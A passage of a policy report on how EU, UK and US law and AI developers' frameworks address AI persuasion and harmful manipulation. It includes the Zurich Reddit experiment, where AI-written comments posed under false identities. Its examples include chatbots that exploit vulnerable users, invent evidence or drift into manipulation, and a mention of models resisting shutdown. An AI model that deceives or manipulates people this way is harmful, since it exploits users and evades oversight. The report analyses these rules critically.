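Another of the Commission's examples, closer to the failures in live learning, is a well-being chatbot that exploits some users' weaknesses and steers them into extreme exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and be seriously harmed, and took no adequate precautions, the system is illegal whatever the provider intended. A vaccine chatbot that learned to tell frightened patients to wait could be illegal on the same grounds if some of them had weak lungs or hearts.

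An audit matters legally because authorities ask what harm the sponsor could have foreseen and what it did to prevent that harm. A sponsor that ignores an audit that found problems is in a weak position. Avoiding audits does not protect the sponsor either, because the test covers harm it could have foreseen as well as harm it knew about.

A second prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission says that loneliness and grievances do not qualify, though exploiting them may still break Article 5(1)(a). Many of the anxious, bereaved and isolated people whom the charity wants to protect would therefore be covered only by Article 5(1)(a), the more demanding rule.

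National authorities enforce both prohibitions, and anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the courts ultimately decide what the prohibitions mean.

Consumer law has a lower threshold. A practice can break the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even without significant harm. But the directive applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it would cover a shop's dishonest chatbot more easily than a charity's or a campaign's.

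### What the suppliers of models have promised

The charity rents its model from a supplier, and the largest suppliers have obligations too. The voluntary Code of Practice mentioned above gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

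The Code's glossary sets out standards for good evidence that would also suit the charity's own audit, including adequate sample sizes, blind labelling and published agreement between labellers. In some cases signatories have to publish a summary of their assessment, which the charity can ask for. The summary is unlikely to help much, because the assessment covers the supplier's model and the charity may since have trained its own version on belief shift.

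Developers also publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold applies to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Half a year later, King (2026) still called the threshold exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

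Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, added a lower tier of "tracked" levels to catch significant risks before they become severe. These levels cover weapons and AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. The framework treats manipulation only as misuse, in which a hostile person uses the model to cause harm, so it doesn't describe the case of an honest charity whose chatbot has drifted. Even when a model reaches the threshold, Google may release it if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which Google judges partly by considering whether rival models are as capable and have few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

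OpenAI has moved in the other direction. An early version of its framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, next to cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed it. A tracked risk now has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the harm to come about.
- OpenAI can measure the capability behind it.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
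- The harm was not achievable in that form with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can put it right.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit its criteria but does not specify which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

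Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who reads this as a shift towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for OpenAI's existing rules. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that persuasion did not even become a "research category". This objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI created that category for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The narrow definition is easier to defend. A framework about mass casualties is poorly suited to dealing with invented statistics in a fundraising letter, and the other rules have some effect, as El and Zou found when OpenAI rejected their election task.

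OpenAI's signature on the Code also means it must keep assessing harmful manipulation for the European market. A sponsor would turn a general model into a persuader by fine-tuning it. But OpenAI's framework assumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the "high" danger level will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

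Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, last revised in July. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments, saying that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. Anthropic's usage policy is more relevant to a sponsor. Since September 2025, it has allowed general political content but prohibited deceptive campaigning and targeting voters.

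### Platforms and political adverts

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms in the EU and places the heaviest duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users there. These largest platforms have to assess how their recommendation and advertising systems contribute to risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and reduce those risks. The Act also prohibits dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or pressure users. The European Commission regards dark patterns as a kind of manipulation that Article 5 of the AI Act can apply to if serious harm is likely.

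Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data that a very large platform doesn't publish, if they need it to study these risks. This could improve research on skewed delivery. Ali and colleagues had to buy adverts to find out who saw them, but researchers with access could in principle ask for the delivery data. The right doesn't cover a charity's own website, so nobody could use it to examine conversations with the vaccine chatbot there.

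Regulation 2024/900 has set separate rules for political adverts since October 2025. A sponsor may target people online only with their explicit consent, and only with personal data it collected from them. It may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as religion or health, or target anyone at least a year below voting age. It must also disclose the targeting, its main criteria and any use of AI.

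Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying that the requirements were unworkable. This prevents skewed delivery of paid political adverts on their services, but it also leaves researchers with no new political adverts to study there. It gives campaigns a reason to move to email, chatbots and unpaid posts, where outsiders see less. Meta also stopped running adverts about social issues, which include some health topics, so it might refuse a charity's adverts for a vaccination campaign in France.

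### British and American rules

A charity that writes only to people in Britain is outside the EU's rules, although its supplier probably is not. Britain has no equivalent of Article 5, and the relevant duties are spread over older laws. Under data protection law, anyone can tell the charity to stop using their data for direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose, and the charity must comply. The Advertising Standards Authority administers the advertising code, which forbids misleading claims by charities as well as companies but exempts adverts that aim to influence voters. The Elections Act 2022 requires digital political adverts to name whoever is responsible for them, but does not require them to be true.

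American rules depend heavily on intent and subject matter. California's bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that posed as a nurse to promote a free vaccine. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It has no wording like "or the effect", so it probably doesn't cover manipulation that a system learned by accident. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent, but its powers generally don't cover charities.

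### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Testing persuasion can harm people. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The members did not know they were in an experiment or that AI had written the comments. Some accounts took on false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

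The team posted about 1,700 comments. For some of them, one model guessed the person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another tailored its argument to that profile. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, which the team used to measure persuasion. A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

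The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand and warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, but the committee's advice was not binding and the researchers went ahead. They said that one of them had read every comment before it was posted, so human review did not stop the false identities. In their instructions to the model, they also claimed that the users had given informed consent.

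The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers argued that they could not have studied persuasion realistically if people had known. They had a point, since paid volunteers may react differently, but experiments with consent can still answer much of the question. Akbulut and colleagues recruited their participants openly, and in the study design King describes, researchers tell participants at the end what was done and why. King says Google is still working out how to run such tests ethically on deeply held beliefs.

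The charity's trials are experiments on people too. It should tell visitors that they are talking to a machine and taking part in a test, let them leave, and give an outside ethics reviewer the power to refuse permission. A holdout group raises fewer concerns because the charity can't afford to write to everyone, and the people it leaves out can still get vaccinated.

### Which rules would have caught the failures

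Each of these instruments would catch some failures and miss others. The table assumes that people follow the rules and that somebody enforces them:

| | Invented evidence | Backlash in one group | Skewed delivery | Manipulation of a small minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's own limits | Yes, if staff label each new version | Yes, if the test of that group is large enough | Partly, from reports by age and gender | Only if staff seek out susceptible users |
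| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if serious harm is likely | Unlikely | No | Yes, if serious harm is likely and someone notices |
| Code of Practice | Perhaps, in the supplier's tests | No | No | Unlikely |
| Digital Services Act | Perhaps, on a very large platform | Unlikely | The best chance | Perhaps, if researchers get the data |
| Regulation 2024/900 | No | No | Partly, for political adverts | Limits the data available for targeting |
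| Google's threshold | No | No | No | Only if misuse could cause large-scale harm |
| OpenAI's tracked categories | No | No | No | No |

Backlash is the failure that outsiders are least likely to find. A letter that lowers vaccination among distrustful people by 3 points may contain no lie and prompt no complaint. Only a comparison with people who got no letter would reveal the drop, and none of these laws requires a sponsor to withhold the letter from a random group. Nobody will have the data unless the charity measures the effect itself or lets its reviewer do so.

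When a system personalises its messages, the European Commission lets authorities consider the effect on specific individuals, which gives a small minority more legal protection. But somebody must first suspect a problem, and people who are pleased with a chatbot, like the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiments, are unlikely to complain to a regulator.
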